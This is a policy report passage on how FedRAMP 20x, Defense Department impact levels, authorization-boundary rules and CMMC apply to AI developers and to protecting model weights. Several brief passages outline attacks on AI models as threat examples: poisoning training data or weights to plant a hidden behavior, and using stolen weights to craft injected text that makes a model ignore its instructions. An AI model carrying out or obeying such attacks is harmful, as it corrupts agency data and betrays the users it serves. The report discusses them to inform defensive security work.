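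Perplexity sells an AI search service that answers questions with cited sources. The service was one of two AI services on the priority track when GSA (2025) announced a direct purchasing agreement with the company in November 2025. It was first certified on February 1, 2026, and its Marketplace entry, FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, still listed it as Class B in May. It reached Class C on October 28, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). The firm 360 Advanced carried out the independent assessment.

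Perplexity's certification is the first at Class C to comply fully with the 2026 rules, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026). OpenAI announced its authorization six months earlier, and the Marketplace also places it in Class C, but OpenAI earned that authorization in the Moderate pilot, before the final rules existed. FedRAMP began labeling pilot certifications as such in the Marketplace on October 21, and OpenAI's entry now gives its type as "20x Pilot". The 2026 rules become mandatory for existing certifications on January 1, 2027, with a grace period that lasts until a service's next independent assessment begins.

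EconoTimes counted three authorizations on Perplexity's FedRAMP Marketplace entry and one on OpenAI's. These figures may understate how much agencies use either service. Will reported that FedRAMP said on its blog that pilot services were already widely used across government, but that it lacked the data to show this in the Marketplace.

Perplexity's case also shows that a certificate may provide little information about the developers behind a service. In 2025 the company's government product let administrators choose among GPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity's own Sonar model, according to CIOL's *Perplexity Secures Government-Wide Contract to Deliver Enterprise AI* (2025). If the certified version works the same way, some of the most valuable model weights it relies on belong to companies that Perplexity doesn't control. Since November 2, the Marketplace has listed the outside resources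 that each service relies on and indicated which have their own certification.

### Where Anthropic and Google stand

Google's Gemini for Government holds a pilot Class B certification, one class below OpenAI's and Perplexity's. Google applied directly and runs its own cloud, so the model's developer is also the cloud provider.

Anthropic has no 20x certification of its own yet, but Will reported that by early November nearly 100 products had begun the process, including one of Anthropic's. Claude's FedRAMP High authorization of June 2025 came through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that runs other companies' models, so AWS answers to FedRAMP for it. A direct certification would require Anthropic to open some of its own systems and practices to an assessor. How much of the company the assessor would see depends on where Anthropic draws the boundary of its service.

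### Whether 20x tests security better

Supporters of 20x argue that a written plan can be out of date a month after it is signed. Schellman notes that an annual report might describe a system as it was six months earlier. Under 20x, a daily check can catch a firewall rule that an engineer loosened the day before, and agencies can look at current results at any time. Assessors watch scripts and security tools run instead of reading documents the vendor prepared. FedRAMP seems to have enforced the use of automation during the pilot, when it reportedly sent back packages in which less than about 70% of the checks were automated.

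One worry about 20x is how much it leaves to the vendor. FedRAMP links 20x's single sentence on least privilege to more than 50 entries in NIST's control catalog. A Rev5 assessor would go through the relevant entries separately, while a 20x assessor decides whether the vendor's measures meet the intent of the sentence. A good assessor could learn more this way than by working through a list, but a hurried one could miss more. Automated checks are also better at examining settings than at examining people, so an engineer whose job requires access to sensitive files could pass every access check and still steal the files.

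Another concern is that FedRAMP had reasons to be lenient in the first AI authorizations. It set the two-month target, assessed the services, certified them and then helped agencies adopt them, at a time when the White House wanted agencies using AI quickly. The usual arrangement, in which the vendor pays the assessor, also creates a conflict of interest. Under its 2026 rules, FedRAMP can still assess services directly, but it describes this as extremely rare.

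The number of reviews may become a bigger problem than the speed of each one. FedRAMP couldn't keep up with demand in the first pilot, and it now hopes to certify thousands of services. Software can check much of each package, which should help, but a person still has to judge whether the vendor is measuring the right things.

20x probably catches everyday mistakes, such as an open port or a forgotten account, better than the older route did because it checks for them continually. The case that it better protects model weights from theft by a foreign intelligence service is much weaker, because its indicators don't require defenses that could stop such an attack. Experience with 20x is also very limited, since the first full Class C certification was only about five weeks old in early December 2026.

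## Getting approval for defense and classified workloads

A FedRAMP certification qualifies an AI service for only the lowest of the Defense Department's four impact levels. For more sensitive work, the service also needs approval from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides and protects much of the department's network. The defense rules are far stricter than FedRAMP's about who runs the servers, where they are located and what they connect to. These rules apply to whoever operates the service, which for a frontier model is often a cloud company rather than the developer.

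### What each impact level requires

The levels come from DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). There were originally six. DISA merged levels 1 and 3 into 2 and 4 without renumbering the remaining levels, according to Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026).

| Level | Information it admits | Controls | Provider's staff with access | Separation from other customers |
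|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and some low-sensitivity information that is not CUI | FedRAMP Moderate | Any nationality | Nothing beyond FedRAMP |
| IL4 | CUI and other mission data | FedRAMP Moderate or High, plus defense additions | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents | Strong virtual separation |
| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High, plus defense additions | As for IL4, with deeper background checks | Physical separation from everyone outside the federal government |
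| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | FedRAMP High, plus defense additions and an overlay for classified systems | US citizens; administrators need clearances | Dedicated, closed infrastructure |

A service with FedRAMP Moderate or High authorization automatically qualifies for IL2, and people reach it over the public internet. An AI assistant that drafts web pages from published material could run at this level.

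DISA's guide uses FedRAMP's old labels, including Moderate and High. Davis Wright Tremaine matches Moderate to today's Class C, and High corresponds to Class D. The guide is also based on the individual controls in NIST's catalog, whereas a 20x certification is based on 46 broader indicators. A vendor with only a 20x certification would therefore probably need more evidence to reach IL4. For IL5, it would need the equivalent of Class D, which 20x offers only as a pilot.

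IL4 allows CUI, which can include personnel records and technical data about weapons. DISA adds some new controls and tightens some settings that FedRAMP already requires, and it calls these additions FedRAMP+. For instance, an administrator's account must lock after three failed logins and stay locked until another administrator unlocks it. The provider must normally keep defense data in the United States or its outlying areas. Most military users connect through a boundary cloud access point, a set of firewalls and monitoring devices between the provider and NIPRNet, the department's main unclassified network.

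At IL5, provider staff who can reach customer data need a high-risk background investigation. Administrators must log in with a hardware token, using a login system that serves only the government infrastructure. The service must also keep working for NIPRNet users if the department cuts its connection to the internet. An AI assistant that depends on live web searches or on a distant commercial server would not meet this requirement.

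An IL6 service is a closed environment on SIPRNet, the department's network for secret information. Its administrators need at least a secret clearance, and the provider must have at least five people who have passed the deeper investigation used for top secret work. The equipment must be in a facility the government has approved for classified information. IL6 is strict enough that the *SL5 Control Catalog*, a proposed standard for defending frontier AI development against governments, uses it as a starting point.

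DISA's guide does not cover top secret work. The intelligence agencies have their own approved cloud services for work above the secret level, and defense customers follow separate policies to use them.

### What these rules do for model weights

The rules on staff and buildings would help protect any weights on the same servers. At IL4 and IL5, the network rules help less than they might appear to. DISA built the access point to protect the department's network from the cloud provider, and according to the guide, it does not protect the cloud application itself. A commercial service at these levels usually stays connected to the internet for its other customers, and its provider may also manage it from a corporate network with connections around the world. A thief who got in through either route might reach the weights without passing through the access point.

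At IL6, by contrast, an intruder on the internet has no ordinary route to the servers, and an insider would struggle to send out terabytes of data unnoticed. The disposal rules also help, because they restrict the reuse of storage hardware that has held classified data. The IL6 copy of a model may well be its best-defended copy, but the developer still has others.

However, stricter separation makes it less likely that safeguards added for the military will also protect a developer's other copies of its weights. At IL2, and sometimes at IL4, a provider can serve military and commercial customers from the same machines, so a safeguard it adds for the military also protects the commercial copy. IL5 and IL6 have the strongest protection, but they rule out sharing machines with the public.

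### How DISA approves a service

The Defense Department approves cloud services in two steps. DISA first decides whether a cloud service is safe enough to hold defense information at a given level. If so, it grants a provisional authorization, which any part of the department can rely on. The office that wants to use the service then issues its own authorization to operate, accepting the risk for its particular system and data.

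A provider needs a sponsor inside the department to reach IL4 or above. An independent assessor recognized by FedRAMP tests the added defense controls, often at the same time as the FedRAMP ones. DISA's assessors check the results and write up the remaining risk, and a DISA official decides whether to grant approval. At IL6, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets companies that handle classified information, also takes part.

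Approved services go into a catalog that military buyers choose from. AWS markets its provisional authorization as reusable evidence that shortens a customer's own approval. To keep an authorization, a provider must meet continuing duties, which Knox Systems says include regular scan results and monthly updates on unfixed weaknesses. DISA can revoke an authorization if the provider falls out of compliance, though it regards this as an extreme measure.

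A provisional authorization covers a particular service, not the company that sells it, and may not cover every way of using that service. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* states that customers who want the protection of its IL5 authorization must use Assured Workloads, a tool that enforces compliance settings, and buy one of the higher tiers of support. An announcement that an AI company has "achieved IL5" therefore gives little information about its research systems.

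The order of approvals also favors companies that have already held classified contracts. A provider generally needs a provisional authorization before it can win a contract for a cloud service outside government premises. But an IL6 authorization requires a cleared facility, and the provider can't get a facility cleared without a contract that calls for classified work. DISA acknowledges that a company with no earlier classified contract cannot obtain an IL6 authorization before an award. An AI developer can avoid most of this problem by supplying its model to a cloud company that already has the authorization.

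### What the 2025 reform changed

On September 24, 2025, the Department of War (2025), as the Defense Department now also calls itself, announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. Officials had spent months promising to "blow up" the department's version of NIST's Risk Management Framework, and MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reported that the construct replaces it. The construct has ten guiding principles and five phases that follow a system's development, starting with its design. It emphasizes automation and continuous monitoring over periodic paperwork.

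The replacement seems to have been less complete than that. The old framework is based on a standing order, DoD Instruction 8510.01, which was still listed about six weeks after the announcement in CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), a Defense Department list of cybersecurity policies. In August 2026, Knox Systems still described a process in which DISA grants a provisional authorization and military offices then grant authorizations under the Risk Management Framework. The two-step process appears to be intact for companies seeking approval in 2026.

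DISA has continued to revise its guide. It published Version 1, Release 2 on January 30, 2025, with a companion for military customers, the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025). Knox Systems, which is not an official source, says the current release is Release 6, from December 2025, so a vendor should check the newer text before relying on details from the older one. The IL5 separation rules are especially likely to have changed, since DISA was already reviewing them with the National Security Agency in January 2025.

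### How a frontier model reaches a classified network

The best-documented example is Claude, which reached classified networks through Palantir and AWS. DISA's rules and the findings of the California court that heard Anthropic's case show roughly how this kind of delivery works.

The developer trains and tests the model on its own systems. At this stage, the developer holds all the copies and sets its own policies on which employees can read the weights. DISA's cloud rules don't apply to these systems unless they also hold defense information or support a service the department uses.

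The developer then gives the host a copy of the model. Because an IL6 service is closed, the files can't come in directly over the internet and need an approved route onto the network, such as physical media that someone has scanned or a cross-domain device, which inspects data as it passes between networks of different classification. Both organizations then hold the model, and the developer depends on the host to protect the second copy.

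The host loads the weights onto servers that DISA has authorized. A server normally has to decrypt the weights to run them, so an administrator with enough access may be able to copy them unless special hardware prevents it. DISA notes a similar risk for defense data, which a provider's staff may be able to reach without permission. When the provider controls the software, DISA addresses this risk by calling for stored customer data to be encrypted and for only the customer to have the keys. But the weights are the developer's property rather than customer data, so the developer has to agree with the host on who holds the keys to them and which of the host's employees may handle the files.

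Next, the military office authorizes its own system and starts sending prompts. Its users can run the model but cannot read the weights. The developer is cut off from the model, as Anthropic was from Claude.

When the developer finishes a new version, it delivers another copy, and the process repeats. The customer and the host may test each version before using it, as they did with Claude. A classified copy can therefore lag behind the commercial one, and the developer can't quickly fix a flaw it discovers after delivery.

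Who holds the accreditation depends on who runs the service:

| Arrangement | Who operates the copy | Who holds the defense approval |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company offers the model as part of its own service, as AWS does with Claude | The cloud company | The cloud company, for its service |
| The developer sells its own service on another company's cloud | The developer runs the application and the host runs the machines | Each needs approval for its own part |
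| The developer owns the cloud, as Google does | The developer | The developer, for its cloud service |
| A contractor installs a copy on the department's premises | The contractor or the department | Usually the department, which authorizes the installed system |

In every case, the military office also needs its own authorization to operate. If a company such as Palantir builds the model into a larger product, that adds another layer. When a provider runs its software on a second company's cloud in a third company's data center, DISA's guide covers all three companies.

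The department's break with Anthropic showed how easily the model can be replaced in these arrangements. Palantir's Maven platform stayed in use while the department replaced the Claude models it relied on. Vincent reported that by September 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael was telling reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Switching so many users to different companies' models within months would have been much harder if approval had depended heavily on each developer's laboratory. Several of these arrangements may now operate side by side under the classified-network agreements of May 2026.

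### What the developer itself has to change

Customers and partners of an authorized cloud company save a great deal of work because they can inherit controls that are already in place and tested, such as building locks, guards and basic network defenses. Knox Systems advertises that a vendor on its platform inherits 60% to 80% of the controls it needs.

A developer that sells its own application on an authorized cloud must still get a provisional authorization for the application, because the host's approval doesn't cover the developer's code or the staff who run it. The developer would have to show, for example, how it controls administrator accounts and handles incidents. But if the cloud company offers the model within its own service, the developer may not need even this assessment. It can then enter the classified market by delivering the model files, without changing its training cluster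 or research machines.

DISA acknowledges in its rules on how providers manage their unclassified services that the department "cannot dictate" the design of commercial offerings that are not dedicated to defense. It recommends that providers separate their administrative systems from those that serve customers, and treats a failure to do so as a risk for officials to weigh.

Some duties do apply to the developer. The most substantial one on record is the vetting behind Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance. A clearance involves the company as well as the product. For example, a provider running an IL6 service needs cleared people in charge of it, including top-level corporate managers. But a clearance is meant to establish that a company can be trusted with the government's secrets. Running a copy of a model on a classified network does not by itself make the model's weights classified,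 so the clearance need not change how the developer guards the original weights.

The developer's engineers must also be US citizens with security clearances if they need access to a live IL6 system to fix a problem. A developer with many foreign researchers would need a separate team for this work. The rule covers only the military's copy of the model, so it does not stop foreign nationals from accessing the same weights in the developer's laboratory.

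A developer that becomes a provider itself takes on more obligations. It must give six months' notice of a change in ownership, so that DISA can review the authorization and customers have time to leave. It can't use defense data for anything its contract doesn't allow, which would normally rule out training on the military's prompts. At IL5 and IL6, DISA adds a requirement that providers control dangerous mobile code (programs that arrive over a network and run without anyone installing them) on their organization's own IT systems as well as in the service. This would make it a little harder to break into a developer through an employee's laptop. It also shows that DISA can write a requirement that covers the whole company when it sees a risk to the service.

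The product changes too. Vincent describes the models on the department's networks as tuned for military or government use, and the versions that staff can use may do less. One official complained that the unclassified GenAI.mil platform had no way to build agents or connect the models to other software, and that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. Leaving out such features gives an attacker fewer ways in, but only on the government's side.

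The department's treatment of subcontractors may offer the best basis for a broader duty. DISA applies its requirements to maintenance contractors who have "the capability to affect the security" of a cloud service. A model developer arguably has that capability even if it never touches the host's machines, because it could deliver weights with a hidden flaw, as the government warned that Anthropic might. If DISA took that view, it would have a reason to ask how developers secure the systems where they produce the weights. Many of the safeguards that stop an outsider from tampering with weights also make them harder to steal. With Claude, the department and its suppliers relied instead on testing each version after delivery. Such testing can reveal some problems with a model, but not whether someone has already copied it.

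## Drawing the authorization boundary and checking whether training lies inside it

An assessor examines only the systems inside a service's authorization boundary. The vendor draws that boundary under a FedRAMP rule called the Minimum Assessment Scope. For an AI developer, the rule determines whether the assessor checks the machines that train the model and store its weights, or only the machines that run it for agencies.

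### The scope test

Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), a vendor must include every "information resource" that meets at least one of two conditions:

- It is "likely to handle federal customer data."
- It is "likely to impact the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of the federal customer data that the service handles.

Where the boundary falls depends largely on FedRAMP's definitions. Information resources include employees, policies and source code as well as machines. "Handle" covers any action someone could take with data, including viewing or deleting it. "Likely" means "a reasonable degree of probability based on context", with no numerical threshold. Federal customer data is the information that agencies supply, and it excludes account details and usage records that the vendor generates.

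The vendor applies the test itself and documents the result in its certification package. Schellman reads the 2026 rules as giving the decision to the vendor. It adds that FedRAMP doesn't want vendors to spend money hardening systems that can't affect agency data. A vendor may describe other systems in a supplement, clearly marked as uncertified. A developer could use a supplement to tell agencies how it protects its training cluster, but it doesn't have to.

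### How the boundary shrank

Vendors once had to include more in the boundary. Under FedRAMP's guidance (2021), it covered federal data and also sensitive information about the service itself. Vendors had to keep information such as details of the service's current weaknesses inside the boundary or in another system authorized at the same level or higher. They could keep less sensitive material, such as system diagrams, on corporate systems that met a separate NIST standard, SP 800-171. A government official worked with the vendor to decide what belonged inside the boundary.

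Even in 2021, development and testing systems had to be inside the boundary only if they used federal data or federal employees had access to them. A training cluster that had never held agency records would probably have been outside it then also.

In January 2025 FedRAMP published a draft policy, RFC-0004, that limited the boundary to services that handle federal information or "directly impact" its security. The draft put login systems, administrative tools and encryption keys inside. Systems such as development environments and corporate email might stay outside if a breach there was unlikely to affect federal information directly. FedRAMP argued that assessing minor systems burdened vendors, assessors and agencies, and could make services less secure by drawing effort away from the systems that matter most.

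In April, FedRAMP (2025) published a second draft, RFC-0005, which replaced "directly" with "likely" and dropped "boundary" from the rule's name. FedRAMP explained that the word caused confusion because the boundary for an agency's own authorization to operate always includes additional systems. It also cited restrictions on new executive branch guidance as a reason to keep the text simple.

The change from "directly" to "likely" matters for training. Under the January wording, a developer could have argued that its training cluster affects agency data only indirectly, through the model it produces. The April wording covers indirect effects that are probable enough but excludes direct effects that are improbable, so it is not simply narrower than the January wording.

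The final rule took effect for 20x on May 30, 2025. FedRAMP (2025) expected it to limit each assessment to "the minimum number of components". In October 2025 FedRAMP replaced "federal information" with "federal customer data". FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025) lists this change among minor updates with no substantive effect.

Federal information includes information created for the government, so it could plausibly include weights that a developer trained for an agency under contract. Federal customer data includes only what an agency's users upload, store or otherwise supply, so the case for including such weights is weaker. They might qualify if they contain traces of the agency's records. Neither term normally covers weights that a developer trained for its own business.

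### Applying the test to a frontier developer

Suppose a developer trains its models on a cluster that never receives agency data. It then keeps the finished weights in a central store. A build and release pipeline packages the weights with the software that runs them, then installs both on two separate groups of servers, one for commercial customers and one for government. Employees log in to all these systems through one corporate identity system.

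| System | Does it handle agency data? | Is it likely to affect that data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government servers | Yes | Yes | In scope |
| Build and release pipeline | No | Yes, because it can install software on servers that read agency prompts | In scope |
| Corporate identity system | No | Yes, because an intruder could use it to log in as a government administrator | In scope |
| Weight store | No | Possibly, if someone could replace the files that the government servers load | Arguable |
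| Training cluster | No | Possibly, if someone could tamper with the model during training | Arguable, but probably out |
| Commercial servers | No | No, while they remain separate | Out of scope |

The developer can change several of these results by redesigning its systems. A separate identity system for government administrators can take the corporate one out of scope, and a separate release pipeline for government can do the same for the commercial pipeline. This separation is often good for agency data, and it reduces the number of systems the developer has to document. But it removes the shared systems through which government requirements could have improved protection of the commercial weights.

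If agencies and companies instead used the same servers, all of those servers would be in scope because they would handle agency data.

The test also treats employees differently even when they may pose an equal risk to the weights. An engineer who administers the government servers is in scope, while a researcher who can't reach those servers but can copy the same weights from the training cluster probably isn't.

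### The argument for including training

An intruder in the training cluster could harm an agency without stealing anything. The intruder could alter the training data or the weights to give the model a hidden behavior, such as changing the figures in any document that mentions a particular contractor. The government servers could run the altered model even if they were perfectly secure. If this can happen, the training cluster is likely to affect the integrity of agency data, and the second condition brings it into scope.

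How well this argument works depends first on what "likely" refers to. FedRAMP doesn't specify whether a vendor should estimate the chance of a break-in or assume one and ask what would follow. The second reading makes more sense, because a well-run login system obviously belongs in scope even though intruders are unlikely to breach it in any given year. On this reading the argument is fairly strong, since an intruder who can change the weights could probably do serious harm.

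The definition of federal customer data is a bigger obstacle to the argument that training lies inside the boundary, because a wrong answer from a chatbot doesn't alter anything the agency supplied. The argument is stronger when the model can edit an agency's records. Claude for Government, for example, can change files in folders that a user attaches. But Anthropic's *Security and data handling* explains that those files stay on the user's device, so a vendor could say the cloud service doesn't handle them in the relevant sense.

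Confidentiality may be a better argument than integrity for including training in the authorization boundary, because a tampered model reads every prompt and could try to send parts of it elsewhere. According to Anthropic, traffic leaves Claude for Government's FedRAMP boundary only for web searches, and by default users see and approve the exact text of each search. Safeguards like this make a leak less likely and give the vendor another reason to leave training out.

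FedRAMP wrote the rule to make assessments smaller, which also counts against the argument for putting training inside the boundary. Its earlier documents usually left development systems outside. The argument could also be too broad, since it would apply to every supplier whose software runs on the government servers and who could therefore tamper with that software. For outside resources that might affect agency data, FedRAMP requires the vendor to document how it uses them, why, and what it does to reduce the risk. The vendor doesn't have to assess each supplier's whole company.

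There is a reasonable case for including the weight store in scope if the government servers load files from it directly. The case for including the training cluster is weaker, and a vendor that left it out would probably be following the rule as FedRAMP intended.

A developer could also weaken both claims without making theft any harder. It could digitally sign each approved set of weights and have the government servers reject any file that doesn't match. An intruder who altered the stored weights would then have trouble getting them onto those servers, but could still copy the weights.

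Theft of the model's weights can affect agency data too, but only through a longer series of steps. The thief could experiment in private until they found text that makes the model ignore its instructions, then hide that text in documents that agency staff might upload. This is a realistic concern, but a vendor could easily dispute that it is "likely".

The training cluster is plainly in scope if the developer trains on agency data, because the cluster then handles that data. The January 2025 draft also barred vendors from using federal information for shared purposes, including in machine learning models, unless the agency agreed. OpenAI's promise not to train on its FedRAMP customers' data protects those customers' privacy, but it removes the clearest reason for an assessor to look at the training cluster.

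If another company hosts the model, the developer's own systems are even further removed from the assessment, as under the defense rules. Anthropic's *Claude for government* describes AI models as "software components, not cloud services", which would make the developer one of the host's suppliers.

### Why the position of the boundary matters

Suppose that in a given year a thief has a 10% chance of stealing the commercial copy of a model and a 1% chance of stealing the government copy. These numbers are made up, and the calculation assumes that the two thefts are independent. The chance of losing at least one copy is:

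1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.109, or 10.9%

| Case | Commercial copy | Government copy | Chance of losing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| Halve the government risk | 10% | 0.5% | 10.45% |
| Halve the commercial risk | 5% | 1% | 5.95% |

Halving the commercial risk lowers the total by almost five percentage points, while halving the government risk lowers it by less than half a point. Even if nobody could steal the government copy, the total would still be 10%, which was the developer's risk before that copy existed. The government copy therefore adds slightly to the risk, even though it is well defended.

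A training cluster with its own 10% risk would raise the total from 10.9% to 19.8%. Halving the government risk would then lower the total only to 19.4%.

Real thefts are unlikely to be independent. If both groups of servers depend on the same identity system, one stolen administrator account could expose both copies. In the extreme case, every break-in that takes the government copy also takes the commercial one. The total risk for the two copies is then 10%, and better protection for the government servers alone doesn't reduce it. Better protection for the shared identity system could reduce the risk to both copies.

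These results depend on the commercial copy being easier to steal. If a developer guarded its commercial servers closely and gave its government copy to a careless host, protecting the government copy would be the better investment.

### What certified services share with commercial ones

OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about their government products to show part of what those products share with the commercial versions.

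OpenAI calls its FedRAMP version of ChatGPT "a configuration of ChatGPT Enterprise", which suggests the two products share much of their software. But a customer can't convert an existing ChatGPT Enterprise workspace to the FedRAMP version, so OpenAI has to create a new one and move the users across. API customers can convert an existing account, though. OpenAI's April 2026 announcement also referred to "FedRAMP account management and backend infrastructure", so at least some of the systems behind the government product are probably separate.

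Anthropic describes a clearer separation. Claude for Government has its own service address and sign-in system, and an account for one product can't log in to the other. An agency can block Anthropic's main websites and still use the core product. The model runs in a dedicated government environment inside Palantir's FedRAMP High boundary. Palantir's FedStart program lets other companies run products in its accredited environment.

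The products still share some code. Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026) describes the government desktop program as built on the same application that commercial customers use. The program also downloads some components from a commercial Anthropic address unless an agency chooses an offline installer.

| What might be shared | ChatGPT and API for FedRAMP | Claude for Government |
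|---|---|---|
| Customer accounts | New ChatGPT workspaces; existing API accounts can convert | Separate |
| Software | A configuration of the commercial product | Same desktop application, with government settings |
| Models | Latest commercial models | Commercial models, usually soon after release |
| Servers | Not disclosed | Dedicated environment inside Palantir's boundary |
| Employee login system | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

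Shared software gives commercial customers some benefit, because a flaw that a government review uncovers needs fixing in both versions. It may do little to protect the weights. The application that Anthropic's products share runs on users' computers, which don't hold the weights. Shared server software, storage or employee logins would matter much more, but the companies disclose least about these.

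Anthropic is next seeking 20x Moderate authorization for Claude Enterprise, its main product for large organizations, and has no confirmed date. This could have a wider effect, but how much it helps protect commercial weights will depend on whether Anthropic certifies the servers that commercial customers already use or creates a separate government version, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

### What an outsider can find out

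Since July 2026, the FedRAMP Marketplace has shown whether a vendor is under a corrective action plan and has kept a public history of each certification. Since November, its product pages have also described the individual services that a certification covers, where the vendor has listed them. These entries don't show how the developer's own systems are laid out, so a reader can't tell from them whether the weight store was in scope.

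More detailed documents go to customers. OpenAI lets agencies review its assessment scope through its trust portal, a website for security documents. Anthropic directs people who want the package for Claude for Government to a FedRAMP request form. People who sign a confidentiality agreement can also get a summary of Anthropic's penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in.

Other certificates on these sites are also limited in scope. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers a public certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The certificate covers the management system for OpenAI's API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, so it shouldn't be taken as a finding about the company's training cluster.

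### Checking a claim to be "FedRAMP authorized"

A buyer or journalist can test such a claim with these questions:

1. **Which product has the certification?** Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*, a reseller's offer page, advertised FedRAMP High "via Claude for Government and through its commercial solution, Claude for Enterprise". A reader could easily conclude that both products had it. Anthropic states that Claude Enterprise is not FedRAMP authorized.

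2. **Whose certification is it?** Claude for Government appears in the Marketplace under Palantir's name. OpenAI lists FedRAMP High and IL5 only for its API and coding product on AWS's government cloud, not for the ChatGPT service it runs itself.

3. **Is it finished and still in good standing?** "In process" means that the vendor doesn't yet have the certification. An announcement may also describe a goal. Palantir announced that FedStart would make Claude available at FedRAMP High and IL5 standards, but Anthropic now lists Claude for Government as High only.

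4. **What type and class is it?** A pilot certification predates the full 2026 rules, and a Class A certification requires much less evidence than Class C.

5. **Does it cover the model and features the buyer will use?** AWS authorizes each Claude model separately for its government cloud, so a new model may not be covered on the day of its commercial release.

6. **Who operates the software?** ChatGPT Gov is a program that agencies install in their own Microsoft cloud accounts. FedRAMP generally treats software of this kind as outside its program, although the cloud underneath is in scope. An agency would need to look at Microsoft's certification and its own authorization.

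7. **Which of the developer's systems did the assessor examine?** An agency can look in the scope documents for the weight store, the release pipeline and the employee login system. If the vendor left one out, the agency can ask what stops an intruder there from reaching the government service.

8. **Where else does the developer keep the same weights, and who has checked the security there?** The certification package doesn't have to answer this. The developer could answer it in a supplement, but a buyer who wants an independent assessor to check the answer will probably have to negotiate for that separately.

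## Meeting the defense contractor cyber clauses and CMMC

FedRAMP and DISA's impact levels apply to services that a vendor runs for the government. A defense contractor must also protect government information on its own computers, including the laptops, email and file servers its staff use to do the work. A few standard contract clauses impose this duty, and the Defense Department checks compliance through CMMC, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. These rules can apply to the machines where an AI developer builds its models, but usually only if government information enters them.

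### The clauses in the order a contractor meets them

The basic safeguarding clause of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the baseline for nearly every federal contractor. It applies when the contractor's systems hold federal contract information, which is non-public information that the government supplies or the contractor produces under the contract, apart from simple payment details. The clause lists 15 safeguards, such as limiting who can log in, escorting visitors and fixing software flaws promptly.

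The duties grow once a defense contractor handles controlled unclassified information (CUI). A clause in DFARS, the Defense Department's supplement to the FAR, then requires the contractor to meet the 110 requirements in NIST's SP 800-171, Revision 2. The contractor must also report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it and keep images of the affected machines for 90 days in case the department wants to investigate. Subcontractors that handle the same information have the same duties.

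Unlike FedRAMP's reporting duty, which depends on harm to federal customer data, this one also covers incidents that affect the contractor's system. A developer that keeps CUI and model weights on the same system would therefore have to report a break-in even if the thief copied only the weights. It would not have to report the theft under this clause if the weights were taken from a research cluster that holds no CUI.

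A separate clause covers contractors that sell cloud services to the department. It points to DISA's security guide, so a developer offering a hosted model follows the impact-level rules for that service and SP 800-171 for any office systems that hold CUI. The CMMC clause requires the contractor to hold a stated CMMC level when it wins the contract and throughout the work.

A rewrite of the procurement rules changed some clause numbers on February 1, 2026, but older contracts still carry the old ones. The table draws on Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by a company that sells compliance software.

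| Subject | Older number | Number since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic safeguarding | FAR 52.204-21 | FAR 52.240-93 |
| CUI and incident reporting | DFARS 252.204-7012 | Unchanged |
| Cloud services | DFARS 252.239-7010 | Not among the changes Secureframe lists |
| Separate duty to self-assess | DFARS 252.204-7019 | Eliminated, because the CMMC clause covers it |
| Assessments by government staff | DFARS 252.204-7020 | DFARS 252.240-7997 |
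| CMMC | DFARS 252.204-7021 | Unchanged |

Civilian contractors may soon face similar duties. In June 2026 the council that writes the FAR proposed a rule on CUI for nearly all federal contracts, with the same 72-hour reporting period. It aimed to finish the rule by the end of the year. The draft uses Revision 3 of SP 800-171, while the defense clauses still use Revision 2, so a developer selling to both defense and civilian agencies might have to satisfy both versions for a while.

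### The three CMMC levels

In the 2020 defense authorization act, Congress told the Defense Department to build a common framework for contractors' cybersecurity. Contractors already had to follow NIST's requirements, but the department mostly relied on their own word that they did. A 2022 review by the department's inspector general found all ten of the research contractors it examined in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. CMMC's two lower levels add almost no new safeguards, and the main change is that contractors must prove they meet the existing requirements.

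| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 (self-assessed) | CUI | 110 | The contractor, every three years |
| 2 (certified) | CUI, usually more sensitive | The same 110 | An accredited private assessor, every three years |
| 3 | CUI in high-priority programs that sophisticated attackers target | 134, of which 24 come from NIST's SP 800-172 | The Defense Department's own assessment center |

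At every level, a senior official must also affirm each year that the company still complies.

A Level 2 assessment starts at 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for most unmet requirements. The lowest possible score is −203. A contractor with at least 88 points can hold a conditional status for six months while it fixes the remaining requirements, according to *A CMMC Pause Deep‑Dive Review with Brett Cox*, a podcast from the compliance firm Summit 7.

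Level 3 comes closest to addressing the threat that frontier developers face, because it is designed for defense against a capable and persistent attacker. The department had planned to start requiring it in November 2027, but that requirement is now on hold, as is the one for certified Level 2.

### Which of a developer's systems are in scope

The rules apply to any contractor system that processes, stores or transmits CUI, or that protects a system that does.

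Suppose the department hires a developer to adapt its model to help mechanics repair military aircraft, and sends the developer 5,000 pages of technical manuals marked as CUI. The file server that receives the manuals, the laptops on which engineers open them, and the cluster that fine-tunes the model on them are all in scope. The login system and security monitoring tools for those machines are also in scope, but the assessor checks them only against the requirements relevant to their function.

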